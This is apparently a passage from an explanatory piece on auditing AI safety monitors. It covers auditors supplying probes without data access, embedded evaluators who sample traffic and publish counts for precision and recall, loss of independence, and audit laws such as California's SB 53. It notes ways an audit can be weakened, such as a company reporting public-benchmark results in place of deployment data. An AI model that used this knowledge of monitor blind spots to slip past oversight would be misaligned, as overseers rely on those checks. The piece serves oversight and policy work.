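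A company can let outsiders learn from its data without showing it to them. At Rakuten, Goodfire supplied the probes without access to production data, and the account still includes results on real messages. An auditor could similarly supply a classifier or a set of test cases and receive only the totals. But the auditor would have to trust the company to choose a representative sample, label it correctly and report every result.

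### Embedded evaluators and audit laws

An embedded evaluator works inside the company and has much wider access than an ordinary auditor. Anthropic announced such a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture in September 2026. To test a monitor, an embedded evaluator could draw a random sample of traffic, label it on the company's premises and observe a silent run, so no conversations would have to leave the company.

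The published result could be a few counts, such as how many flagged and unflagged conversations the evaluator read and how many positives each sample contained. Readers could use these to calculate precision and a lower limit on recall without learning anything about individual users. Counts for very small groups would need more care because they might identify someone.

The main drawback is reduced independence. Goyal and colleagues contrast a few embedded evaluators, who have extensive access, with a larger group of outside auditors, who have less access but more independence. An evaluator who depends on one company for work and access may hesitate to publish a bad result. Companies and evaluators may also disagree about what to publish, and Reuters reported on one such dispute in October 2026.

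Laws could give auditors rights that don't depend on a company's goodwill. New York City, California and the European Union have passed laws that require audits or related assessments of some systems, and a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026 would require audits of frontier AI companies. How useful such laws are depends on their details. For example, California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but defines them so narrowly that the Hugging Face breach did not qualify.

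Goyal and colleagues recommend that rules specify access, data and computing power together for each kind of audit. For a monitor, the most important data would be a random sample of recent traffic, including unflagged conversations, with the model version and threshold in use at the time. The auditor would also need to repeat the test after major updates. If a law required an audit but not deployment data, a company could comply by reporting results from a public benchmark.
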